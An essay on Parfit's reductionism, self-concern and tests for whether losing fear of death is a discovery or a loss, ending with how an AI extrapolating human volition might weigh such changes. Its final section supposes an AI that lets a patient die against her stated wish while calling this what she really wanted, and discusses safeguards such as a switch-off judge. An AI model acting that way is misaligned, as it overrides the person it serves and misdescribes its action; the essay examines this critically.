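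If self-concern came before any belief about personal identity, a Reductionist cannot revise it by tracing it back to a mistaken belief. She can only erase it or attach it to something else, and Yudkowsky's default is to re-attach it. The natural object is whatever has always been present when she looked ahead to her own future. In ordinary life, this is a person who has her memories, intentions and character because of what she is like now, and so a person to whom she bears Relation R. She will therefore dread her operation next week about as much as before.

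This gives something like the Moderate Claim, but with a weaker foundation. Rescuing the value shows only that she already has special concern and that learning what she consists of is not in itself a reason to give it up. It does not show that Relation R gives her a *reason* for that concern.

She may also believe that any future person must be either wholly her or not her at all, or that her soul will outlive her body. If these beliefs depend on the further fact, she can give them up, along with the comfort and fear that grew out of them. She might stop being terrified of losing something deep and indivisible. She might also stop thinking that reason requires her to care equally about every part of her future, if she thought so only because she would be just as much herself at eighty.

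Rewinding does not lead to the Extreme Claim, because she keeps the feeling after discarding the theory and can attach that feeling to Relation R. To stop caring specially about herself, she would have to erase the feeling too. Parfit came to mind death less but still dreaded pain, so he seems to have rewound a theory and rescued the feeling underneath it.

It is unclear where the theory stops. Most people are sure that "Will it be me?" always has an answer, and this conviction may be inborn rather than picked up from religion. Buddhist writers who distinguish innate from philosophical self-grasping think that something of this kind is inborn. If they are right, we are in the position of the aliens with the Hive Queen. We could accept Relation R as close enough to what we wanted, or try to make the world fit the conviction, for instance by never letting anyone copy us.

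Yudkowsky suggests asking what we would have thought if we had always known the truth and nobody had told us to be upset about it. Bensinger, in *When is a mind me?* (2024), applies a similar test to teleporters, suggesting that if people had grown up using them, stepping into one would seem no more remarkable than walking through a door. This is probably true, but people also get used to things that harm them. We can use the test to work out which attitude would feel normal, but we need a further argument to show that it would be correct.

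In *What counts as death?*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, writes that in an important sense a new person replaces him at every moment. He cares about these later people much as he cares about friends and loved ones, because they share his personality and will carry on his projects and relationships. He advises anyone who finds this view horrifying to try believing it for a week, and expects that they will soon be acting quite normally.

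This translation seems to work as a guide to action. Karnofsky has as much reason as anyone to save money and look both ways before crossing the road. But it doesn't restore all of ordinary self-concern, since people do not anticipate a friend's experiences as their own. Karnofsky says he probably lacks most people's fear of death, because he has already changed enough to have gone most of the way to death several times. The translation can therefore change how someone feels about dying without changing his everyday choices.

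### Copies, division and gradual change

Heat is an easy case because the same kind of motion is present in everything hot. Yudkowsky notes that humans would have a harder problem if they had always classed the heat of chilli peppers with the heat of a fire, since they would then have to decide whether to keep the old feeling about both. Self-concern is more like this harder case. The person who wakes up in my bed tomorrow will have my memories, my character and my brain, and nobody else will have them. I have never had to choose among these, so my concern doesn't show me which to follow if a future person has only some of them.

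Suppose a machine scans a woman's brain and makes an exact copy while she goes on living. Bensinger argues that because there is no soul that could go to only one of them, both later people are equally her future, and she should anticipate the experiences of both. He means that there will be two people who each remember being her, not one person having both sets of experiences. *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat self* starts from much the same case and reaches the opposite conclusion. It accepts that the copy would be conscious, but argues that the original consciousness ends when its brain does, whether or not a copy exists. Bensinger attaches self-concern to the pattern in the brain, while the second essay attaches it to one particular brain's consciousness. In *Anticipation and Prudential Concern*, Weber proposes a third object for anticipation, continuity of experience,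 and distinguishes it from identity. If this means an unbroken stream, the view needs to account for dreamless sleep.

A reader of Bensinger's essay gives an example in which it is easy to decide what to do. You will be copied next week, and then you will sit a physics exam while your copy sits a chemistry exam. If you want good marks in both, you should revise for both, because you and your copy will each remember the revision. It remains unclear whether you should feel nervous about one exam or two.

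In Parfit's My Division, re-attachment gives no single answer, as the formula PI = R + U shows. Until now, everyone's self-concern has been directed at something with both parts, Relation R and uniqueness (U), since Relation R has always held to only one future person. The rule that we should feel about the parts as we felt about the whole doesn't settle what to feel when one part is missing. A rescuer who wants to treat division as survival therefore also needs Parfit's separate argument that U has little value. Karnofsky considers an odder case, in which surgeons join each half of his brain to half of somebody else's. He would care about the two resulting people more than about strangers, but less than about himself an hour from now.

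Gradual change causes a different problem. Suppose de Blanc's agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left. By his translation, the second position in the new corridor is worth 1, the middle position about 0.5, and the fourth nothing. If we treated the Combined Spectrum in the same way, we would give the person in the middle of the range half of our usual concern. But the figure of 0.5 comes from treating the middle position as an even chance of being in either of two old ones, even though the agent knows where it is. Similarly, a Reductionist in the middle of the spectrum does not face an even chance of death. She knows everything that will happen, but the translation treats whether she will survive as uncertain, when in fact that question has no answer.

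Perhaps each person's own attitudes should settle these cases. Bělohrad (2015), in *Subjective Theories of Personal Identity and Practical Concerns*, examines three theories on which a person's identity results partly from her attitudes towards certain mental states and actions, and objects that it is unclear what their supporters mean by "personal identity". A rescuer could drop the term and ask each woman whom she cares about in this way. But if two equally well-informed women gave different answers about their copies, neither could show that the other had mistranslated the old concern, which is the arbitrariness that worried Dai.

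### The ancestors' ghosts

Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts when there are no ghosts. The question seems easy because ghosts that don't exist can't be unhappy. Demski's follow-up of the same name (2021) makes it harder by imagining a society in which nearly everyone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors. People there appeal to what the ghosts would want to explain why honesty and hard work are good, and even why murdering relatives is wrong. Someone who stops believing in ghosts then has to work out what to do about the other values they had explained this way.

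Demski describes the first three reactions in the table. A fourth is to reinterpret the belief itself. The right-hand column gives the corresponding reactions to Reductionism.

| Reaction | No ghosts | No further fact |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the values and drop the explanation | Go on being honest and hard-working | Go on dreading pain and saving for old age |
| Drop every value the belief supported | Keep pleasure and beauty, and care little about truth or family | Care about suffering, but no more about one's own |
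| Keep some of the values | Ask which ones the belief distorted | Keep the dread of pain, but not the fear of losing something deep |
| Reinterpret the belief | Honour one's ancestors in a looser sense | Go on caring about "me", meaning Relation R |

If a man stopped believing in ghosts and at once lost interest in telling the truth, few people would think he had discovered his true values. He had connected honesty with ghosts, but there are good reasons to be honest without them. If self-concern is like honesty, the Extreme Claim is a similar overreaction. But if it is like leaving food out for the dead, a person who keeps it after accepting reductionism has not understood what reductionism implies.

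Demski adds that the believer may not trust his own reaction. He knows he would end up believing and doing something, but he cannot tell whether it would be good, and he would want to think about it more wisely than he can now. A student of Parfit's could reasonably feel the same. If her fear of death vanished the afternoon she finished the book, she might want another standard for judging the change before relying on it.

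### Whether rescuing protects a mistake

The case against rescuing self-concern is that the method tends to preserve people's values whether or not those values were sound. Yudkowsky says that the point of moral philosophy is not to be amazing and counterintuitive, and he counts it in a rescue's favour if things look normal afterwards. Parfit thought that our ordinary view of ourselves was badly wrong and that our attitudes might have to change with it. Anyone who makes normality the default has already put part of the burden of proof on Parfit.

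A magistrate who hates witches learns that nobody has magical powers, and that the people he called witches were mostly poor women who had quarrelled with their neighbours. If he felt the same way about these women as he had about witches, he would go on hating them. Yudkowsky can reply that the hatred depended on a mistake, so the magistrate should rewind it. This is right, but we can say it easily only because we know which part of his attitude depended on the mistake. The dispute about self-concern is over which part of it depends on a mistake about personal identity.

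An inborn feeling is not necessarily safe to rescue either. People may be born with some distrust of anyone who looks unfamiliar. If looking unfamiliar turned out to consist in having slightly different versions of a few genes, we would not want anyone to transfer their distrust to those genes. Yudkowsky's default allows for this because other considerations can override it. But then we have to use those considerations to decide whether self-concern is more like valuing warmth or more like distrusting strangers.

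The comparison with heat also assumes that what people valued is still there. Moving particles melt ice and warm our hands, which is all anyone wanted from heat. Swinburne wanted more from survival than Relation R, and if Reductionism is true, that something more never existed. He is like a man who treasures his grandmother's ring and learns that it is a replica. It would not help him to hear that "grandmother's ring" refers to the replica. Demski allows that there may be no good translation between two pictures of the world, and would prefer a method that fails gracefully in that case to one that always picks the best available match.

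This objection to preserving self-concern is strong in the case of someone like Swinburne, who has thought about the question and says he cares about the further fact. It is much weaker for most people, who have never asked themselves what their survival consists in. If the right response depends on what a person's concern was attached to, two people could learn the same truth about themselves and be right to respond differently.

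Another reader of Sotala's essay remarked that, if Reductionism is true, wanting to live as long as possible looks like caring about an arbitrary group of future conscious moments. Someone replied that this is arbitrary for a person who cares mostly about himself, but that preferences generally are. Anyone who uses this reply to argue that self-concern isn't a mistake can't also say that a person who has lost it has gone wrong.

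Keeping an old value can also preserve old errors. Jozdien, in *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024), imagines an eighteenth-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls because he is wondering whether to eat meat. We could explain at length that he doesn't really care about souls, or we could take him to be asking whether animals matter morally, and say yes. The short answer may well lead him to treat animals better, but it will leave him believing that they have souls, and he may start to worry about where those souls go after death. A Reductionist who rescues her self-concern and still talks about what will happen to "me" runs a similar risk. If she has to decide whether to enter Parfit's cubicle, the word may bring back her old conviction that either she will wake up on Mars or somebody else will.

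## Tests for telling a discovery from a loss

At thirty, Ruth is afraid of dying. She reads Parfit, argues about him with her friends for several years, and at forty finds that the thought of her death bothers her much less. She is glad, but she might be just as glad if she had merely gone numb.

The change is a discovery if it corrects a mistake about what she has reason to care about. Calling it a discovery therefore implies that her old fear was stronger than her reasons for it. It is a loss if it removes something of value without correcting a mistake, which implies that her old concern was worth having and not mistaken.

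Some changes are neither discoveries nor losses. A man who goes off coffee was not wrong to like it, and it hardly matters that he has stopped. Other changes are partly both. Suppose a man with a cough learns that he doesn't have cancer, and is so relieved that he never sees a doctor again. He was right to stop being terrified, but he has also lost a sensible caution. Ruth's self-concern might likewise fall to the right level and then keep falling, so we should judge weakened self-concern separately from abolished self-concern.

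### What a mistake about value could be

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit held that there are truths about what we have reason to want that don't depend on what anybody does want. The man who doesn't mind agony on future Tuesdays has a reason to avoid it, however consistent and well informed he is. *The despair of normative realism bot* describes the general position, on which judgments about value are true only if there are normative facts beyond the natural ones. So Parfit was a Reductionist about persons but not about reasons. On this view, Ruth has made a discovery if she always had less reason to fear death than she thought, and her feelings after a lifetime of reflection are only evidence of whether she did. If Parfit was right to tell Cogito that we have some reason to care about our own futures, a moderate weakening of self-concern could be a discovery, but complete indifference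 would be a new mistake.

Subjectivists think that something is good for a person because she has the right sort of desire for it (Sobel 2009, *Subjectivism and Idealization*). If any desire will do, Ruth cannot have discovered anything. At thirty she had reason to dread death because she dreaded it, and she has less reason now because she dreads it less. But most subjectivists want to allow that desires can be mistaken. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart, for example, without knowing that they would make each other miserable. Subjectivists therefore appeal to what a person would want if she were better informed. On this view, Ruth has made a discovery if her new attitude is closer to the one she would have if she were better informed.

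There may be no truths about value of either kind, or Ruth's attitudes may be too muddled to settle the matter. She could then still discover that she has no soul, but she would have to decide, rather than discover, how much to mind dying. Calling the change a loss would mean only that it was bad by somebody's standards, such as her own at thirty.

### Did the old concern depend on a false belief?

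Sobel gives subjectivists a reason to distrust desires that depend on false beliefs. If a woman wants to marry her sweetheart only because she has the wrong idea of him, then in a sense her desire is for the man she imagines. Sobel doesn't deny that she wants to marry her sweetheart, but he claims that a desire is more genuinely for its object if it would survive an accurate understanding of that object, and that subjectivists can reasonably give such desires more authority.

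To use this test, Ruth has to work out how much of her old fear depended on the further fact. If she has lost only the fear of losing something deep and indivisible, the change looks like a discovery. If she has also lost her dread of pain, it looks like an overreaction, because she could have kept that dread by basing it on Relation R. It would not be an overreaction if, like Swinburne, she had cared about the further fact all along.

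Learning the truth can destroy a desire that never rested on a falsehood. A man who loves sausages visits a factory and never wants one again, although he had no previous opinion about how people make them. By Sobel's standard, he had not liked sausages as they really are. It seems more natural to say that they were as good as he thought and the visit spoiled them for him. Ruth's fear may have faded in the same way when she stopped believing in the further fact. She needs to show that her false belief had been a *reason* for the fear, not merely that the two disappeared together. Parfit and his critics disagree about this, so the test won't settle the matter for anyone who hasn't already taken a side.

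### Would a fully informed adviser endorse the change?

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, explains a person's good by imagining an adviser. The adviser, A+, is an actual person, A, given unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination and complete knowledge of his body, mind, history and circumstances. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's place, rather than what A+ wants for himself, because their situations differ. A+ has no use for more information, for example, but A may need it badly.

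Lonnie, a traveller abroad, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, would want him to want clear fluids instead. According to Railton, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and tastes, not because Lonnie-Plus recommends them. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to a physicist who knows everything relevant about a sample of uranium and assigns a probability of one fifth to a certain rate of decay. She chooses that figure because it is the real probability, which does not depend on her choice.

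Ruth-Plus would know whether there is a further fact and how much Ruth will change in the next forty years, but her advice might not tell us whether Ruth has corrected a mistake. Ruth-Plus might want Ruth to be calm if she were going to die next week whatever she did, and frightened if she had found a lump and was putting off seeing a doctor. In both cases the advice depends on what the attitude would do for Ruth. Her attitude might be useful without being justified, like that of the man paid to be indifferent to future Tuesdays. We would have to ask Ruth-Plus how much concern Ruth's future merits, apart from the effects of that concern. Railton's adviser may not have an answer, because Railton defines Ruth's good by what the adviser would want her to want.

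Giving someone these powers might also change what she cares about. Railton admits this, and compares it to how asking people about their preferences tends to change those preferences. The problem is serious for self-concern. If Ruth-Plus could imagine a stranger's toothache as vividly as her own, she might care about both equally. That might be an insight, or only an effect of her extraordinary imagination.

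Sobel argued in 1994 that no single adviser could know what every possible life would be like. For example, an adviser who has been kissed many times can't experience another kiss as someone who had never been kissed would. Ruth-Plus would similarly need to know both what it is like to have never doubted that one has a soul and what it is like to have thought through all the arguments against souls. Sobel nevertheless considers informed-desire theories the most plausible accounts of well-being available.

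In Norlin's (1995) summary, Connie Rosati doubts both that the adviser is coherent and that we should listen to her. The adviser must fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness to compare them, but most people can fully appreciate a life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could become either sort at will might have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Even if such an adviser were possible, a person might not care what she wants. For example, someone who has no empathy and points out all her friends' faults may be unmoved by an adviser who feels those friends' discomfort.

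Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that the adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one couldn't exist. He also points out that her objections apply to an adviser who knows everything about the options, but not to one who knows only what the person herself is capable of knowing. This more modest adviser is much more useful to Ruth. She would be Ruth after reading both Parfit and his critics, with no distress clouding her judgment. But many philosophers already come close to this description, and they disagree.

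Zhuang (2025) raises another objection about authority in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*. Zhuang imagines David, who is miserable in a foreign city and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his flat. With full information David would love music, but he may have no feeling for it now. If so, Zhuang argues, the ideal David's enthusiasm gives the actual David no reason to go. If we rely instead on what David already likes, his good depends on his present state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. Zhuang also suspects that the account is circular if only the ideal David can tell what he would want.

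Sobel answers part of this well. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream may not want it, yet he may find on tasting it that it suits him perfectly. David might enjoy the festival in the same way. But the ice cream suits the palate the taster already has. If Ruth-Plus is calm about death only because full information has given her a different character, Ruth can fairly ask why that calm should count as hers.

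Railton allows that an adviser might find several sets of wants equally good, so Ruth-Plus might approve of both ordinary self-concern and a somewhat weaker kind. She would be much less likely to want Ruth to have no self-concern at all. Railton expects an adviser's wishes to correspond fairly well to what keeps a person physically and mentally healthy, and Ruth would be in some danger if she did not care what happened to her.

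### Does the change survive a different order?

Railton thinks we often know how one new piece of information would change someone's desires. If Lonnie learned that he was dehydrated, for example, he would stop wanting to act on his craving for milk. We could work out what a fully informed person would want by adding such pieces one at a time, if their order made no difference in the end, which Railton admits is a big "if". He adds that people's desires tend to become more alike as their beliefs do. Parfit, Wolf and Johnston hardly fit this pattern, since they all came to deny a deep self but reacted very differently.

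The order in which someone settles her beliefs could affect how she reacts. Someone who accepts that Teletransportation is about as good as ordinary survival can be reassured about the machine or alarmed about ordinary survival. Ruth will probably be reassured if she has studied My Division first, but she may be alarmed if she has spent the past month convinced that the machine kills people. In each case she keeps the belief she settled first and uses it to revise the other.

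Ruth can't unread the book, but she can find out what happened to people who came to the arguments from a different starting point, such as Catholics, Buddhists and readers who met Parfit's critics first. If nearly all of them came to fear death less, she would have better evidence that the arguments changed her, rather than the way she came to them. She has little such evidence so far. Professional philosophers, who have met the arguments in many different orders, are almost evenly divided over whether the traveller survives.

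Even if everyone who read eight hundred pages of metaphysics lost interest in the future, whatever order they read them in, their agreement would not be conclusive evidence of a discovery, because the reading might simply have tired them.

Disagreement is not conclusive either. A woman isn't mistaken in loving her husband just because she would have married someone else if she had gone to another university. If there are independent truths about how much to fear death, readers who disagree about it cannot all be right. But if Ruth's own attitudes determine her reasons, several conclusions may be acceptable for her. Failing this test makes it harder to call the change a discovery, but it doesn't show that the change is a loss.

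### Does the earlier person accept the process?

The tests so far take no account of what Ruth at thirty would say, although it is her fear that has gone. The philosopher L. A. Paul explains why this matters and is awkward in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about most. In Paul's best-known example, you can choose to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say it is wonderful and that no human can understand what it is like. Paul thinks having a first child is a real case.

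Paul argues that people can't make such choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and picking the one they prefer. They can't imagine the new life properly, and living it would change the preferences they use to judge it. A vampire's enthusiasm for being a vampire is poor evidence that a human should become one, because the change may have produced the enthusiasm. Paul suggests that people ask instead whether they want to find out what the new life and its preferences would be like.

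Giving up belief in the further fact is less drastic than becoming a vampire. Ruth can read Parfit's report beforehand and learn that he still minded pain. But she may not know what it is like to think about her own death without fear, and if she becomes calm, she will probably approve of being calm.

One useful test is whether she accepted the process, not whether she would have liked the result. If she had to approve of the result in advance, no unwelcome change could count as a discovery. At thirty she might have agreed to follow the arguments wherever they led, if she also heard the other side and took her time, but refused a pill that would make her equally calm overnight. Parfit's Russian socialist clearly rejects a process in advance.

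One objection is that this test lets a prejudiced person rule out a discovery by refusing to accept it. The magistrate who hated witches might have refused to listen to any argument that there were none, but if somebody had persuaded him against his will, he would still have made a discovery. Acceptance isn't enough for a discovery either, since Ruth could willingly have a hypnotist change her attitudes. Her agreement matters most if her reasons depend on her own attitudes, because her attitudes at thirty were as much hers as any she has had since. If there are truths about what to fear that don't depend on her attitudes, her agreement mainly shows that nobody has wronged her.

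### Did reasons cause the change?

Sobel mentions a further defence of informed desires, in the spirit of Hume. Reason is for finding out what is true, and desires cannot be true or false because they don't describe anything. But a desire that someone forms using accurate information is as influenced by reason as a desire can be. On this account, Ruth's new attitude deserves more trust if arguments and evidence produced it than if a blow to the head did.

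Ruth can check whether her calm about death depends on the argument for Reductionism by asking what would happen if the argument failed. Suppose a friend finds a mistake in it, and Ruth agrees that the mistake is fatal. If her fear returns, at least in part, her calm probably did depend on the argument. If she stays perfectly calm, something else is now keeping her calm, whatever first made her so. Parfit's redescription of his death does poorly on this test, and so do the short passages that changed people's patience whether or not the passages were true.

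The main objection is that it is hard to say where reasons stop and mere causes begin. If Hume is right, no argument can by itself oblige Ruth to fear death less, so every change in what she basically cares about must involve something besides reasoning. Railton accepts this. He expects a desire to lose some of its force when someone becomes vividly convinced that full reflection would not support it, but he grants that perhaps neither reason nor logic requires this, and that the adjustment may be "merely psychological". So the test is better at distinguishing an argument from a blow to the head than at distinguishing a good argument from one that is only emotionally moving.

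A change that bypasses reasons can also leave someone better off. For example, a man who is terrified of flying bangs his head and permanently loses his fear. His attitude now fits the evidence about air travel, but only by luck, and the bang gives him no reason to think it is correct.

### Enoch's question

Most of these tests favour attitudes that a person forms when she is well informed, reasoning well and hearing both sides. David Enoch asks why anyone who denies that there are independent truths about value should care about these conditions. In his example, which Sobel retells, it makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the position of the hands determined the time, a watch with a flat battery would be as right as any other. Similarly, if Ruth's desires make things good for her, Enoch sees no reason to correct her desires first.

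He thinks this leaves subjectivists with a dilemma. They can count people's actual desires, which fits their theory but gives absurd results, as with the high-school sweetheart. Or they can count idealized desires, which gives better results but makes sense only if there is already a right answer for the idealization to find. Enoch does not think plausible results are enough to justify idealizing, because many theories could be rigged to produce them. He also does not think subjectivists can appeal to our habit of seeking more information before we decide what to want, because he says we have that habit only because we implicitly believe in independent facts about value. He makes an exception for subjectivists who admit that they are revising our ordinary idea of value. According to Sobel, Parfit explicitly agreed with Enoch. This fits Parfit's later view that reflection matters because it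 helps us see reasons that were there all along.

Sobel answers with an example about ice cream. To find out which flavour someone likes best, we might clean her palate between tastes, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. These precautions give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and we can take them without knowing in advance which one she ought to prefer. Subjectivists can likewise say that they idealize people's desires to give them an accurate idea of what they are choosing between. In a further reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch presses his complaint that such theories rarely let all of our actual responses count. Dale Dorsey takes a position between them, arguing that subjectivism does require us to idealize people's attitudes, but not in the way that most subjectivists do.

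Sobel's answer is convincing for ice cream, but it is harder to apply to Reductionism, because a life with a further fact need not feel any different from a life without one. If the point of informing Ruth is to show her accurately what it would be like to live through her options, she may not need to hear about Reductionism. Sobel notes that David Lewis required only perfect imagination, not knowledge of every truth, whereas Bernard Williams required freedom from false belief. Ruth could therefore have kept her belief in the soul and still been well enough informed by Lewis's standard, but not by Williams's. Sobel can say that an accurate understanding covers more than how things feel, and that someone who wants to survive ought to know what survival is. This is sensible, but it makes the verdict on Ruth depend on which kind of idealization we choose. Sobel reports Arthur Ripstein's view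 that we can't choose between idealizations without looking at their results, and that judging the results requires an independent standard.

### Verdicts

The table assumes that Reductionism is true and that Ruth began with ordinary attitudes, including a dread of pain and a fear of losing something deep.

| Test | Unchanged | Weakened | Abolished |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Keeps a mistake | Discovery, if only the fear of losing something deep has gone | Overreaction, unless all her concern was for the further fact |
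| Informed adviser | May approve | May approve | Would probably object |
| Different order | Wolf ended here | Parfit ended here | Perry's view comes close |
| Earlier self | Nothing to accept | Passes if she agreed to follow the arguments | Same, but she would have had more reason to refuse |
| Caused by reasons | Passes if she has weighed the arguments | Passes if her fear would return should the argument fail | Passes only if she also has reasons for the Extreme Claim |

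It is reasonable to count weakened self-concern as a discovery, although this depends heavily on the false-belief test and therefore on what Ruth's fear was about. The case is much weaker if she stops caring about herself altogether. To defend that change as a discovery, she would need the Extreme Claim as well as Reductionism. She would also have lost the attitude that makes people look after themselves when nobody else will.

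### The later self's authority

Several of these tests give weight to what Ruth would think after long reflection. But after forty years of reflection, she might be only weakly connected to the woman who began it. If she has concluded that weak connectedness is a reason to care less about a later self, it may also be a reason for her younger self to defer less to that later self's opinions. The more reflection changes her, the less clear it is that her conclusions represent the views of the person who began it.

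This matters little if there are independent truths about value. Lonnie can take a doctor's advice about dehydration without being connected to the doctor, and Ruth at seventy could be an expert on death in the same way. It matters more if Ruth's reasons come from her own attitudes. Then she has to listen to the older woman because the older woman's attitudes are in some sense hers, and Reductionism makes this a matter of degree. Railton could answer that his adviser need not be anyone's later self, since facts about Ruth as she is now determine what is good for her. But we would still have to predict what those facts would lead an adviser to want, and the adviser might have very little in common with Ruth.

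Ruth would not avoid the problem by reflecting in small steps and checking each evening that she still agrees with what she thought that morning. Each day's self would approve of the next and be strongly connected to it. But the Russian landowner might also have approved of every small daily change in his opinions, and still have become the man his younger self had asked his wife not to trust.

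## How an AI that extrapolates human values could treat the change

Ruth can take years to decide whether her calm about death is a discovery or a loss. An AI acting on someone's behalf might have only an afternoon to decide, and the person might never have read any philosophy. One proposal is that the AI should do what the person would want after idealized reflection. If reflection could weaken the person's wish to stay alive, the AI has to decide how to treat a change that has not happened yet.

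### What extrapolated volition idealizes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A respects his decision but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky says Fred's volition is for box B.

Most volitions are harder to work out. Yudkowsky asks what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The third condition covers cases like Fred's decision to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. He adds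 the fourth condition because people form their values among other people, and an AI should not predict what Fred would become alone in a padded cell.

In principle, the AI would model Fred's mind closely enough to predict what he would think if he learned new facts, reflected for a year, or kept maturing for another fifty years.

Several of these conditions could affect self-concern. Someone who knew more might stop believing in a further fact about identity, and someone who thought for longer might accept the Extreme Claim or the Moderate Claim. The third condition could weaken self-concern independently of Parfit's arguments, since many people wish they were less selfish.

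Yudkowsky also describes three ways an extrapolation can be unreliable. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred might end up wanting any of several things. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. The distance is short for box B, because he would agree at once that he wants it. If the distance were long, he would find his own volition incomprehensible.

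### Combining people, and the safeguards

Yudkowsky's AI would act on the wishes of humanity as a whole, and only where those wishes cohere. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Where people's futures depend on decisions they have not yet made, the AI should leave their options open.

The AI should also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky thinks it should trust warnings from our distant future selves much more readily than their instructions to do something. Suppose those selves will probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

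As another safeguard, the AI should extrapolate people's values in the way they want. It asks whether Fred wants a particular desire to count before it asks what his extrapolated self wants. Fred could therefore insist that his fear of death count, or ask the AI to ignore it. This gives him some control, but he may answer differently before and after he reflects, and the AI must still decide which answer to use.

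If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the project should fail visibly and safely. An immature AI should stop and call a programmer instead of guessing. Yudkowsky also considers appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the system off. He worries about giving one person even this power, because good changes can appall people from an earlier time. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, some of them by its improvements.

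### Later views of the proposal

Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that the rules about how much agreement the AI needs probably did not belong in its first program, because they could make that program too hard to replace with a better one. He left the old passages in and added a note.

His later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, treats extrapolated volition as an ideal for a very advanced AI that its builders already know how to align with complicated goals. It recommends that the first powerful AI carry out limited tasks instead. It also covers conflicts between people's extrapolated wishes. For example, if nearly everyone would still object to being turned into paperclips but people would disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

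One way to combine people's values is to have representatives bargain over the future, with one person chosen at random deciding everything if the bargaining fails. Thomas Cederborg objected to this fallback. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to make everyone else's life hell, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. A 1 per cent chance of losing 100 outweighs a 99 per cent chance of gaining 1, so the others would do better to hand over the whole future than to let the bargaining fail. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to use a random dictator as the starting point for bargaining.

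Other critics reject the aim itself. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) objects to the assumption that an imaginary, idealized state reflects people's values more truly than the messy preferences they express now. Enoch raises a similar problem when he asks why anyone should idealize desires. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also aims to help people flourish, but does not assume that flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint. It prefers immediate, practical goals and expects many actors to pursue them.

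### A patient and a stranger

Suppose a patient can have a treatment that will give her five more years of life, or let it go to a stranger who would gain ten. She has told her AI, which has to act on her volition, that she wants to live. The AI gives each year of the stranger's life a weight of, say, 0.1, because that is roughly how much she cares about strangers.

| Weight on each of her own years | Her five years | The stranger's ten years | Result |
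|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary self-concern) | 5 | 1 | Treatment wins 5 to 1 |
| 0.65 (Moderate Claim, with a connectedness discount) | 3.25 | 1 | Treatment wins 3.25 to 1 |
| 0.1 (Extreme Claim) | 0.5 | 1 | Treatment loses 0.5 to 1 |

The figure of 0.65 comes from the earlier example of a pain forty years away. Most people stay much more closely connected to themselves over five years, so the discount is, if anything, too steep here. Even with this discount, she keeps the treatment. The AI would give the treatment away only if it lowered the weight on her own years below 0.2, and the weaker self-concern Parfit reported is nowhere near that low.

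An AI that adopted the Extreme Claim would let her die against her spoken wish, and would describe this as respecting what she really wanted. But if neither claim can be refuted, she could accept either after reflecting well, so "what this patient would want after reflection" may have no single answer. Yudkowsky calls this "spread" in a person's volition. More computing power would let the AI measure the spread, but wouldn't remove it.

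### Whether reflection converges

The fullest recent case against expecting people to agree after reflection is *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could change the long-term future. It argues that people's moral agreement today is weak evidence that they will agree later, because they have reflected so little. They are like two people who leave the same spot in different directions and are still close after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

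AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and obvious errors in reasoning. Forethought expects that people will one day have enough computing power to run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. But if there are no independent truths about value, each person still has to decide which arguments count as persuasive, how much weight to give intuition against simplicity, and how far she is willing to move from her present views. Different choices would lead people to different views even if nobody made a mistake.

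If there are independent truths, Forethought thinks people are more likely to agree about them but less likely to want to act on them. A person who suspects that after countless years of reflection she would no longer put her partner's interests above a stranger's would probably still buy her partner a birthday present. Likewise, the patient could ask for the treatment even if she believes her wisest self would give it away.

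Forethought is mostly asking whether humanity will agree closely enough to bring about a nearly ideal future, which is a very demanding standard. The patient's AI needs only her own reflections to agree, and only on whether the weight is above or below 0.2. If a thousand simulated reflections gave weights scattered between 0.4 and 1, they would disagree widely about how much she should care about herself but still agree on the treatment. The AI has a problem if a substantial number of them accept the Extreme Claim. It can't rule this out in advance, because the choices Forethought lists can vary within one person as well as between people.

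The AI safety researcher known as Davidad is more hopeful. In *Dialogue*, a discussion of whether goodness is a natural category that any capable mind would discover, he argues that recent AI models have grasped what it is to be good rather than merely mirroring human values. He places this shift somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. If he is right, a good AI would probably know not to let the patient die by stealth. But it still might not know how much she should care about her own future, since equally good people might differ over whether to keep the treatment or give it away.

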